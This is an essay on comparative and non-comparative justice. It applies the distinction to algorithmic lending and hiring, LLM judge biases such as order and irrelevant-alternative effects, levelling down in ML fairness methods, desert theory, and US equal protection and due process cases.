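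In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka focuses on people, such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to those they decide about. Susienka argues that someone facing life in prison, or the loss of cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Leaving the decision to AI degrades the person's dignity, on this view, even if human experts would agree with the result. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) similarly argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that they sometimes violate these duties by using automated systems.

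These claims are non-comparative, because sending everyone to the same machine would not satisfy them. They concern how someone reaches a decision, like a student's right to careful marking. If they are sound, an algorithm could give a defendant the sentence he deserves and still not give him everything he is due.

It is less clear how much such a claim should weigh. Suppose an innocent man can choose between a judge who listens carefully but convicts one innocent person in ten and a program that convicts one in a thousand. He could reasonably choose the program. He may lose something that Susienka is right to value, but it would be strange for the state to insist on the judge for the sake of his dignity. The argument is much more persuasive when the judge and the program are about equally accurate.

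Giving a person consideration also requires more than having a human approve the score. Susienka notes that COMPAS was not meant to be used alone but often is in practice. A judge who approves fifty scores an hour is not giving anyone much consideration, and neither is a magistrate who mechanically applies the same five questions to every defendant. The magistrate has the capacity that Eggert describes, and we can blame her for not using it, but that does little to help the defendant.

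### Language models and the borrower's letter

Kiviat wrote that algorithms can work only if people become cases. Language models make this less true, because they can read what a person has written. Rosa could explain in a letter that she was unconscious when the ambulance came, and the lender would not need a data column for that. A model could also read the hearing records in which Manchanda and colleagues found the reasons for some of the magistrates' unusual decisions.

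But if the lender trains the model to predict defaults, Rosa's letter becomes one more thing to compare with other people's. In a 2019 analysis of more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper, an American lending website, Oded Netzer, Alain Lemaire and Michal Herzenstein found that people who later defaulted were more likely to have mentioned hardship, family or God, and to have pleaded for help. A model that learned this pattern might take Rosa's whole letter into account and still judge her by other people's defaults, lowering her score because of the facts that excuse her debt.

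A lender could instead use the model as an auditor and ask it what Rosa ought to get, but it is uncertain whether the model would give her circumstances the right weight. In 2025 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges. Some versions of the case portrayed the defendant sympathetically, and some had a lower-court ruling that followed precedent. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, while precedent influenced the model. The model did better if the defendant's personal qualities were legally irrelevant, though a defendant asking for mercy might prefer the judges. The study is evidence that reading a story and giving it weight are separate abilities. It is weaker evidence of how a lender's model would treat Rosa today, because newer models may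 respond differently.

Letters also create a comparative problem. Two borrowers with the same hospital bill may describe it differently, and the one who writes better, or has better software to write for her, may get the loan. The lender can test for this by giving the model the same facts in several wordings. Checking whether a letter is true is harder. A hospital can confirm the date and amount of a bill, but a loan officer and a language model would both struggle to verify why someone didn't pay it.

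## Judging each applicant alone or ranking applicants against each other

A lender or employer that uses a language model to read applicants' letters can give it one letter at a time or several side by side. The lender or employer can also decide by applying a fixed standard to each applicant or by ranking applicants against each other. A bank might lend to anyone who scores above 700, while an employer with room for 20 interviews might invite the best 20 of 100 applicants. Feinberg counted sharing out a limited good, as the employer does, as a comparative situation.

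### The changed-pool test

The two kinds of decision differ in whether the decision about one applicant can change when the other applicants change. Suppose an employer interviews the top 20 of 100 applicants, and Irene comes twentieth with a score of 712. Then a late applicant scores 760, so Irene drops to twenty-first and loses her interview, although her own score hasn't changed. If the employer had instead promised an interview to everyone who scored above 700, Irene would have got one with or without the late applicant.

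The test also identifies rankings that look like fixed standards. Suppose an examiner sets the pass mark at 60 because that lets through the best fifth of the class. A stronger class would have faced a higher pass mark, so the examiner has ranked the students.

This test changes only the other applicants and keeps the past cases that an algorithm learned from the same. Nadia's credit score fell when her bank added records of earlier customers, but the bank used those records as evidence about her, and the earlier customers were not competing with her for the loan.

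A decision can depend on the pool in two ways. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish an independent score, f(x, q, cᵢ), from an interacting score, g(x, q, cᵢ, C), where x is the situation, q is the question, cᵢ is the candidate and C is the whole set of candidates. If the employer scores people independently, a newcomer can push Irene and her rival Karl down the list but can't change their order. With interacting scores, a newcomer can reverse it.

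Sometimes the choice between two options should depend on a third. Li and colleagues give the example of choosing the median. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but if 1 replaces 8, the median is 2. Employers seldom want the median applicant, but one who is building a team might reasonably prefer Karl to Irene once somebody with Irene's skills has joined.

| How the employer decides | Can a newcomer cost Irene her interview? | Can a newcomer reverse the order of Irene and Karl? |
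|---|---|---|
| Scores each applicant alone and applies a fixed threshold | No | No |
| Scores each applicant alone and takes the best 20 | Yes | No |
| Compares applicants side by side and takes the best 20 | Yes | Yes |

### What a rejected applicant can complain about

If a bank has promised loans to everyone with a credit score above 700 and refuses an applicant with 720, her complaint is non-comparative because we can settle it by looking only at her file and the bank's rule. The same is true if a clerk mistakenly recorded her 720 as 690.

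When the late applicant displaces Irene, she has no complaint if the employer scored everyone correctly, because her application alone never entitled her to an interview. If the employer skips her and invites someone who scored 705, she has a comparative complaint. She also has one if the employer reads her application correctly but credits Karl with a degree he doesn't have, and he takes the last place. That mistake concerns only Karl's merits, so Irene can't discover it from her own file.

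She still has a non-comparative claim to have her merits assessed correctly. Suppose the employer overlooks her nursing certificate and ranks her sixtieth. She can object without seeing anyone else's application. But to show that the mistake cost her an interview, she would need to know about the other applicants, since a correct assessment might have raised her only to fortieth.

The changed-pool test therefore classifies decisions but not the complaints people make about them. Ranking people also doesn't cancel what they are already due. If 1,500 people qualify for a benefit and the office has money for 1,000, it might rank them all correctly by need. The 500 left out still haven't received what the rules promised them, and their complaint is against whoever set the budget.

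Some mistakes matter under only one of the two rules. If an employer scores everyone ten points too low, the ranking stays the same. But if applicants must score above 700, the same mistake excludes everyone whose correct score is between 701 and 710.

### How irrelevant style affects language models

Researchers often use language models to judge texts, such as other models' answers, and several have compared scoring one text at a time with choosing between two. Their results are evidence of how language models behave, but most of these studies are about measuring quality and draw no conclusion about justice.

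In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of answers in two ways: by comparing them side by side, and by scoring each alone from 1 to 7. They then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 per cent of cases when comparing side by side, and in about 9 per cent when scoring each answer alone.

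The separate scores do not seem to have been stable only because they were crude, as when a judge gives every answer a 6. Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers that broke one or more formatting instructions, and made these worse answers more assertive. The larger models' side-by-side verdicts then became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions, but their separate scores favoured the better answer about as reliably as before.

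The two methods also differed when neither answer was better. Scoring the answers separately produced a tie in 85 to 93 per cent of such pairs, depending on the model, but comparing them side by side produced a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent. An employer who compared applicants side by side would often get a winner when there was no reason to prefer either one.

### Order and chance

Side-by-side verdicts can also depend on which text comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24 per cent of pairs for the most consistent model and in 53 per cent for the least consistent, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

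Repeating the same comparison can change the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same two answers 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the majority. When the models scored the answers separately, the two scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan chose the answers for their similar quality, so pairs with a clear winner would probably give steadier results.

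The effect of order doesn't always go the same way. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models favoured options near the start of a list, and that this preference grew stronger as the list got longer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of hiring, found the opposite with four other models, which chose the better of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of the models chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a standard adjustment.

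If a model compares two applications and Irene loses an interview because hers came first, she has a comparative complaint, since the model favoured her rival for a reason unrelated to either of them. She could not have this complaint if the model had read each application alone.

### A third candidate who cannot win

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire a nurse. The first candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the second had six and three. Adding a third candidate, with two and five, made the models more likely to choose the first. The third candidate had less experience than the first in both areas, but more experience of patient care than the second.

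GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, but Tripathi and colleagues found a similar effect when two Llama 3 models ranked three texts. Replacing one text reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on where the replacement appeared.

A stronger late applicant gives the employer a reason to take the interview away from Irene. The third nurse gives the employer no reason to change the decision, because she can't win and an employer who wants only the best nurse learns nothing from her about the other two. The second nurse can fairly object if she loses because the third nurse applied.

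### Names in hiring tests

Side-by-side comparison may also give more weight to facts that should not count. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented profiles of freelance developers one at a time. Women's names and Arabic names made little difference to the average score. When the model ranked profiles in threes, names, education and the prestige of past employers all had a larger share of the total weight, so details that barely change a score could decide the order of two similar candidates.

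Hoffmann and colleagues call this result preliminary and leave the question to future work. Their appendix prints the same instructions for both tasks, asking for a score out of ten, so it is unclear exactly how they asked for a ranking.

Other studies suggest that the way researchers ask for a verdict can create apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models rated at least 94 per cent of résumé pairs as ties when ties were allowed. When the models had to choose, most picks went to whichever résumé came first. The forced choices also produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 in comparisons with Anglo candidates, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when the models could choose a tie.

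Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference that survived statistical correction. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who ignores order could therefore easily mistake its effect for prejudice, though these results don't prove that the models treat every group alike.

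### Problems with scoring people alone

Scoring applicants one at a time removes the effects of order and of other candidates, but the scores can still be wrong. Roy and colleagues tested this with 210 résumés for 14 jobs, including some résumés that lacked required qualifications. Missing qualifications affected scores from 0 to 100 more reliably than they affected yes-or-no verdicts. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when a résumé lost three required qualifications, but when the model had to answer yes or no, it still shortlisted that résumé every time.

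The same score also meant different things for different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff best matching each model's own yes-or-no verdicts ranged from 53 to 73, so an applicant with 60 would pass one model's cutoff and fail another's. Similarly, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that some models mark more strictly than others, and that scores vary with which AI model wrote the application. An employer that changes models but keeps the old threshold unintentionally changes its standard.

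Irrelevant details can also affect scores when each applicant is scored separately. Roy and colleagues found no significant average difference in scores between surnames from India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. Yet one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Each score looks plausible alone, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

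Comparison can also make a choice more accurate. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested how Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options, sorted texts such as customers' banking questions into categories. Adding an option shifted the odds between the two leading options, even when the new one was plainly irrelevant. When they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, this effect disappeared, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69 per cent with separate questions and 85 per cent when it chose from the full list.

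This is the best evidence here against judging candidates alone, but a banking question has one correct label, whereas two applicants may both deserve an interview. Li and colleagues got mixed results when a small model chose software tools and parts of web pages. Side-by-side scoring was slightly better for choosing tools, and separate scoring was much better on one set of general choices. Seeing all the candidates also didn't ensure that the model compared them well. After general training, the side-by-side model found the median of a set of fees only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent once a tenth of its training consisted of tasks that required comparison.

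### Choosing a design

A fixed standard suits decisions where the law or a promise settles what people are due, such as a benefit, a licence or a pass in an exam. The decision-maker should assess each person alone and check each requirement separately, so that a rejected applicant can see which one she supposedly failed. Language models may be unreliable even at checking single requirements. When Roy and colleagues asked models about individual qualifications, the models noticed between 26 and 87 per cent of the missing requirements.

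The case against a fixed standard is that it doesn't depend on how much there is to share. The civil servant who bankrupts the programme by deciding every claim on its merits has applied such a standard faithfully. When places are limited, the employer has to rank applicants, but it can first score each one alone. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), a model scores each résumé against the requirements of the occupation, and the scores determine the ranking. A stronger newcomer can still displace Irene, but a weaker one can't, and the employer can show her how it assessed her application. If she and Karl tie for the last place, they can draw lots.

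This design works less well when scores are too rough to separate people near the cutoff. A one-point difference between the twentieth and twenty-first applicants may be noise, and comparing those two directly may help. The employer should then present them in both orders, repeat the comparison and allow ties. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 repetitions for the majority verdict to have a 95 per cent chance, on average, of matching the verdict from all 50.

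Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, are more optimistic about building rankings from pairs, and argue that a model that judges pairs correctly can sort a long list. They made pairs of résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had and at least one more relevant qualification. When the difference was one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 87 to 93 per cent of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44 to 50 per cent. Most models, including these two, erred mainly by failing to choose rather than by choosing the weaker candidate.

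But their definition of "better" doesn't cover two candidates with different strengths, such as the first two nurses, and real applicants often differ in this way. Pairwise choices can then go in a circle, with Irene beating Karl, Karl beating a third applicant, and the third beating Irene. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 8 to 11 per cent of the cases they checked with two Llama 3 models. An employer who gets such a circle has no winner and has to go back to what the job requires of each applicant.

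## When equality is reached by making someone worse off

An employer who has one interview left and can't choose between Irene and Karl could treat them equally by interviewing neither. Whoever would have got the interview is then worse off, and the other is no better off. This is called levelling down, and how we judge it depends on how much weight we give to comparative and non-comparative justice.

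### Two people who each deserve 10

Suppose two people, A and B, are equally virtuous and each deserve 10 units of pleasure, but A has 4 and B has 8. Hurka's individualistic principle concerns how far each of them is above or below 10. The holistic principle concerns the ratio between their shares, which should be one to one.

For the first principle, let each person's penalty be the square of their distance from 10, so that each further unit of shortfall adds more to the penalty than the last, as on Hurka's curves. For the second, Hurka plots one person's share against the other's. Distributions with the right ratio lie on one ray from the origin and score 5. Those on the opposite ray, where virtuous people suffer in proportion to their virtue, score −10, and the rest score in between according to their angle. If the score falls evenly, it drops by 1 for every 12 degrees. A's 4 and B's 8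 put their distribution about 18 degrees from the first ray, so it scores about 3.5.

| A has | B has | Total penalty (lower is better) | Score for proportion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 72 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 16 | 16 | 72 | 5 |

Cutting B's share to 4 is worse on the individualistic principle but better on the holistic one. If 2 of B's units could go to A, leaving both with 6, the change would be better on both principles. The principles conflict over the cut because A gets none of what B loses.

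The holistic principle can't distinguish between the last four rows, and it doesn't apply when there is only one person. The individualistic principle counts the two shortfalls but not the gap between them, so the penalty would still be 40 if A and B had lived centuries apart. Hurka concludes that a theory of desert needs both principles. Hurka expects many people to see the cut in B's share as an improvement in one respect, whatever they think of it overall. The same applies to levelling up when both people already have more than they deserve. If A has 12 and B has 16, giving A another 4 increases A's undeserved excess but removes the disproportion between them.

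Others see no improvement at all. Hurka quotes Phillip Montague, who called it "plainly unacceptable" to deny some people what they deserve because others aren't getting what they deserve. The usual objection is that the cut is bad for B and does nothing for A, so it seems to be better for no one. The philosopher Larry Temkin replies that we already accept that some things are bad without being bad for anyone. Many people think it bad if sinners live better than saints, even if making the sinners miserable would not help the saints. This is a fair reply to anyone who believes in desert. But it doesn't tell us how much a better pattern is worth, and we can't weigh 1.5 points of proportion against 32 points of penalty until somebody decides how much a point of each should count.

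Shelly Kagan, whose work on desert Hurka partly follows, also gives each person a best amount but doesn't use the ratio. For Kagan, comparative desert is satisfied when each person loses the same amount of value by missing their own best amount. The verdict is the same for A and B, because they deserve the same amount, but it changes when people deserve different amounts. Suppose Cora deserves 20, Dan deserves 10, and there are 15 units to share. The ratio gives Cora 10 and Dan 5. If every shortfall of the same size is equally bad, Kagan's version gives Cora 12.5 and Dan 2.5, so each falls short by 7.5.

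Ratios also give odd results when one person deserves pleasure and another deserves pain, since doubling the first person's pleasure would require doubling the second person's pain. Hurka avoids this in criminal punishment by applying the ratio only to punishments, with no punishment at all as the limit.

### Executing some of the guilty

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down the country's death-penalty laws, which had left juries free to decide when to impose the penalty. Hurka separates two arguments behind the decision. One was that juries discriminated, sentencing black murderers to death more often than white murderers whose crimes were otherwise similar. The other was that juries followed no discernible standard. Justice Potter Stewart compared receiving a death sentence to being struck by lightning. In 1976 the court accepted new laws that required juries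 to find specific aggravating factors before imposing the penalty.

Opponents of the death penalty could have argued that juries were sentencing people to death who didn't deserve it, but this non-comparative complaint is hard to make in court because it requires showing that particular juries were wrong. Justice William O. Douglas instead imagined a law exempting anyone who earned more than $50,000 from the death penalty, and wrote that it "would plainly fall". Everyone executed under such a law might deserve it, so if the law is unjust, it is because of whom it exempts.

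Ernest van den Haag, a defender of the death penalty, rejected this reasoning in 1978. The guilty, he wrote, "do not become innocent or less deserving of punishment because others escaped it". The philosopher Stephen Nathanson replied in a 1985 article, *Does It Matter If the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* In his example, a teacher warns that anyone who plagiarises will fail, catches three students and fails only one. That student deserves to fail, but can still complain of injustice if the teacher spared the other two for reasons unrelated to what they did. Nathanson adds that juries may also be arbitrary in deciding who deserves to die, and van den Haag assumes that they get this right.

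Van den Haag is right that a murderer's guilt doesn't depend on what happens to other murderers. Nathanson's example shows that the murderer may still have a complaint, because the state singled him out for his race. It doesn't show that the state should abolish the death penalty, since executing more white murderers would also end the inequality.

Hurka considers three objections to abolition on comparative grounds. The first is that nobody would accept the same reasoning in the other direction. If a country executed only black rapists, and death is too severe a punishment for rape, we would not want it to execute white rapists as well. Hurka answers that the discrimination still makes things worse than they would be if everyone faced the same excessive penalty. But punishing someone too much is worse than punishing them too little by the same amount, so the harm of extending the excessive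 penalty to more people can always outweigh the gain in proportion.

Dolinko objects that the argument would abolish every punishment. Suppose murderers deserve 25 years, and courts give black murderers 25 and white murderers 20. We could reduce the sentence to 20 for everyone, but if the courts then gave white murderers 15, we would have to reduce it again, and so on down to nothing. Hurka replies that each reduction does more damage to individual desert than the last. With the squared penalty, cutting a sentence from 25 years to 20 adds 25 to the penalty, and cutting it from 20 to 15 adds another 75. If closing the gap is worth 60, only the first cut is justified. However, on Hurka's own measure, a five-year gap is more disproportionate between short sentences than between long ones, so closing it becomes more valuable as sentences get shorter. The reply therefore works only if proportion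 isn't given too much weight.

Finally, the police never catch some murderers, and no one thinks this is a reason to stop punishing the rest. Hurka suggests this is partly because catching them would cost money needed for other things, and because we mind inequalities the state causes more than those it allows. We may also care about the risks people face beforehand. If unsolved murders are spread evenly across society, every murderer runs the same risk of execution, whereas under discrimination black murderers run a higher one. Hurka thinks this may explain why arbitrariness seems less objectionable than discrimination, since a lottery among murderers would also give them equal risks.

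Abolishing the death penalty is levelling down only if we measure by desert. A murderer who deserves death but goes to prison gets less punishment than he deserves, but he is better off, whereas B is worse off when his share falls from 8 to 4. Executing more white murderers, by contrast, would make people worse off for the sake of equality. So someone can support abolition on comparative grounds without thinking it is ever good to take a benefit from one person when nobody else gains.

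### Fairness methods that lower accuracy for every group

Suppose a cancer-screening program finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group of patients and 70 of every 100 in another. Equal opportunity requires the two rates to be the same, and the hospital could achieve this by making the program miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group. Nobody would knowingly choose this kind of levelling down, but a programmer who tells the computer only to close the gap may cause it unintentionally.

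Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, used cancer screening as an example and tested two fairness toolkits, which are software for reducing gaps between groups. They found that many fairness methods close a gap by making the better-off group, or even every group, worse off. They blame researchers for treating strict equality as the default meaning of fairness.

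In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus, Russell and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition programs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to detect attributes such as eyeglasses. They compared accuracy for people labelled male with accuracy for everyone else. Every existing fairness method they tested reduced accuracy for both groups. The methods still appeared to work because accuracy fell further for the group that had been doing better, which narrowed the gap.

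There are two reasons for this. First, a program that guesses at random satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, so adding mistakes is one way to move towards it. Second, large image-recognition programs can memorise the photographs they learn from. They then make almost no mistakes on those photographs for either group, so a fairness method has no gap to correct until the program is given new photographs.

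Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, found the same problem in a much simpler program that predicts people's incomes. With Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit, the program was perfect on its training data and showed no gap between groups, but on new data its true positive rates differed by 8.8 percentage points. Their own toolkit, also called OxonFair, adjusts the program using data held back from training, and it left a gap of 1.1 points. Both versions were 81 per cent accurate on new data.

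Zietlow and colleagues tried to help the worst-off group directly. Their method repeatedly finds the group on which the program performs worst and creates new training images by blending photographs from that group. They tested it on four groups, defined by sex and whether a person had the attribute in question. On the full set of photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent. Although some people lost, this was not levelling down, because others gained.

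With two groups and fewer photographs, accuracy rose slightly overall and for the worse-off group, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25 points. An inspector who looked only at that gap would have preferred the program that was less accurate for the worse-off group. Accuracy isn't a sufficient guide either. In another of Zietlow and colleagues' tests, their method raised accuracy but lowered true positive rates, which would be a bad exchange in cancer screening.

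### One approval and nineteen refusals

Levelling down can also be the easiest way to satisfy a measure that compares individuals. Ben-David and colleagues describe a decision rule that approves only one person in a set of similar people. Suppose a bank approves Hanna for a loan and refuses 19 similar applicants.

We could measure the unfairness by counting the people who can point to someone similar who did better, which gives 19 out of 20, or 95 per cent. Or we could count the decisions the bank would have to change to make the rule fair. That gives only one, or 5 per cent, because refusing Hanna makes all 20 results the same. Ben-David and colleagues suggest thinking of each person with a comparative complaint as a possible lawsuit. The bank gets rid of all 19 by refusing Hanna's loan. They point out that the original rule was better for Hanna and no worse for anybody else.

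Whether the bank should refuse Hanna depends on what the applicants are due, which the comparative measure leaves out. If all 20 ought to get loans, refusing her wrongs 20 people instead of 19. If none of them should, her loan was a mistake and refusing her corrects it. If the bank can afford only one loan, it can draw lots, so that one applicant still gets the money and each has a 5 per cent chance, which satisfies Dwork and colleagues' version of individual fairness.

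### Minimum standards for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead. Rather than requiring groups to have equal results, the designer sets a limit on how badly the program may serve any of them. If H_g is the harm to group g, such as the share of its cancers that the program misses, and h is the limit, the program should make as few mistakes overall as it can, provided that:

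H_g ≤ h for every group g

With a limit of 10 per cent on missed cases, the screening program passes for the first group and fails for the second, where it misses 30 per cent. Making the program worse for the first group can't help it pass, which is a big improvement on requiring equality. The limit also makes the standard non-comparative at the level of groups, since each group's result can be checked without looking at the others.

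Delaney and colleagues measured the trade-off on 26 attributes in the celebrity photographs. For each attribute, they required the program to find a minimum share of the people in every group who had it, and they compared two ways of meeting this requirement. One lowers the threshold for everybody until the worst-off group reaches the minimum. The other, OxonFair, sets a separate threshold for each group.

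| Minimum share found in every group | Accuracy with one threshold for everyone | Accuracy with OxonFair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| 75% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 81.8% |

A higher minimum reduces accuracy with or without separate thresholds, but the loss is smaller with them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that separate thresholds are a form of positive discrimination and may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons.

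A minimum of this kind is also too easy to meet on its own, since a program that sends every patient for further tests finds every cancer. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) explain in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that a hospital shouldn't do this even if it could afford to, because unnecessary tests frighten people and invasive ones occasionally kill them. The designer therefore has to limit false alarms as well, or at least count them as mistakes, as Mittelstadt and colleagues' formula can.

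Levelling up may not help the people it is meant for when the decision is about a loan. In the loan example, the bank approves 56 of the 100 applicants in group A and 38 of the 100 in group B. To equalize the approval rates without refusing anyone else in A, it would have to make 18 more loans in B. Only 6 of the people it refused in B would repay, so at least 12 of the new borrowers would default, and default can bankrupt a borrower. Levelling down is no better, because the bank would have to refuse another 18 people in A, at least 10 of whom would have repaid.

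If the bank has money for only 94 loans, it can't level up without taking loans away from someone. Goethals and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of places, minimizing the greatest harm to any group equalizes harm across groups. As long as one group is better off than the worst-off group, moving a place to the worst-off group reduces the greatest harm. If the harm is being refused, the bank approves 47 people in each group, so nine applicants in A lose their loans and nine in B gain them. Levelling down here would mean leaving some of the money unused.

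Goethals and colleagues also measured how much such transfers reduced the share of positive predictions that were correct when the number of places stayed the same. Averaged over different numbers of places, equal opportunity lowered that share by 1.4 percentage points in the COMPAS data, and statistical parity by 2.6. The reduction varied widely with the number of places.

Some researchers keep the goal of equality but restrict how a designer may reach it. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) considers only programs that are Pareto efficient, where no group's results could improve without another's getting worse. This rules out a screening program that finds 70 per cent of cancers in both groups if one that finds 90 per cent in the first and 70 per cent in the second is available. It would still allow a program that finds 80 per cent in both, although the first group would do worse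 than it would at 90 per cent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a stricter condition, that groups do equally well and none does worse than it would without a fairness requirement. No program can meet that condition if places are limited and the groups start out unequal, because one group can gain only if another loses.

Minimum standards prevent levelling down only if nobody turns them back into a comparison between groups. Hertweck and colleagues warn about measures that require the same share of each group to have enough of something. If 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another have enough medicine, a hospital could satisfy such a measure by reducing both shares to 70 per cent.

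Meeting a minimum standard doesn't settle every comparative complaint either. Suppose a screening program finds 99 per cent of cancers in one group and 90 per cent in another, and the minimum is 90. Missing more cancers in the first group to make the rates equal would be perverse. But if the gap exists because the hospital paid for careful testing on the first group and not on the second, patients in the second can object to how it spent the money. Like Nathanson's student, they can have a good complaint even when levelling down would be a bad way to answer it.

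Standards for groups also give Hanna little protection, because the bank can refuse her and keep every group above its minimum by approving someone else. A rule that no individual may end up worse off than before would protect her, but it would protect her equally if she had got the loan because the manager is her cousin. It would be better to ask what each person is due. The bank could then withdraw a favour that Hanna had no claim to, but the hospital could not justify missing a patient's cancer on the grounds that it misses as many in another group.

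## How courts and regulators divide the two complaints

The due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which dates from 1868, mostly covers non-comparative complaints. It forbids the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Comparative complaints mostly fall under the amendment's equal protection clause, which forbids the states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws".

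Justice Robert Jackson described the practical difference in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). New York City had banned advertising on vehicles because it distracted drivers, but it let businesses advertise themselves on their own vans. A delivery company that sold advertising space on its trucks challenged the ban and lost. Jackson agreed with the result. He wrote that when a court strikes down a rule under the due process clause, the government may be unable to regulate the conduct at all, whereas under equal protection it can try again with a rule that covers more people. Jackson valued this as a safeguard, since officials are less likely to impose an unreasonable burden if they have to impose it on everyone.

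### Laws that burden too few or too many people

In *Comparative and Noncomparative Justice*, Levine and Pannier (2005) apply Feinberg's distinction to constitutional cases, including laws that burden too few people or too many. New York's advertising ban burdened too few. The delivery company couldn't claim that its advertisements were harmless, only that the advertisements the city still allowed were just as distracting. If the city had banned those too, the company would have had no complaint.

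An Oklahoma law let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the difference with drunk-driving figures, which showed that police had arrested about 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 and 0.18 per cent of women the same age. The law therefore burdened too many men, since it restricted a hundred because of what two had done. A 19-year-old man who never drove after drinking could object that the state had no reason to restrict him, regardless of what it let women do.

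The US Supreme Court struck the law down under the equal protection clause in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), so Oklahoma could have complied by making women wait until 21 as well. That would have met the young man's objection that women his age could buy beer, but not his objection that he was a safe driver.

A lending threshold usually produces both kinds of mistake. In the loan example, the bank refuses 18 people who would have repaid and lends to 22 who default. The 18 can object that the reason for refusing people doesn't apply to them. Someone who was refused and would have defaulted can only object that the bank lent to 22 people who also defaulted.

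### An answer to the wrong complaint

Levine and Pannier mainly advise courts not to answer the complaint that a decision is wrong in itself by saying that everyone is treated the same. Even if true, that reply addresses a different complaint.

*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) shows how easily a court can give this kind of answer. Alfred Smith and Galen Black lost their jobs at a drug rehabilitation organisation after taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a Native American Church ceremony. Oregon then refused them unemployment benefits. They argued that the state could not penalise them for practising their religion. The Supreme Court answered that Oregon banned peyote for everybody and had not aimed the ban at any religion, so the state could apply it to them.

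The two men would have had the same complaint if Oregon had never made an exception for anyone, so that answer did not address it. It would have been a good answer to a complaint that Oregon tolerated recreational use of peyote and punished only religious use. The majority also reasoned that if religious belief excused people from general laws, each believer could decide which laws to obey. This reason does address the men's complaint, because it concerns what a believer is entitled to. Congress was not persuaded, and in 1993 it passed a law under which a rule's general application is not enough to justify a substantial burden on religious practice. Since 1997 that law has bound only the federal government.

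The Supreme Court treated the two complaints separately in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967). Virginia had convicted a white man and a woman who was not white of marrying each other, and it argued that the law punished both partners equally. The justices rejected this argument under the equal protection clause because whether a marriage was a crime depended on the spouses' race. They also held that the state had violated due process by denying the couple the freedom to marry, a violation that forbidding everyone to marry would not have cured.

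### Where the clauses and the principles part

The clauses correspond only loosely to the principles, partly for historical reasons. The equal protection clause binds only the states, so it did not cover the segregated schools of Washington, D.C. In *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled against those schools under the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government. The pupils' complaint was comparative, but they won under the clause that usually covers non-comparative complaints.

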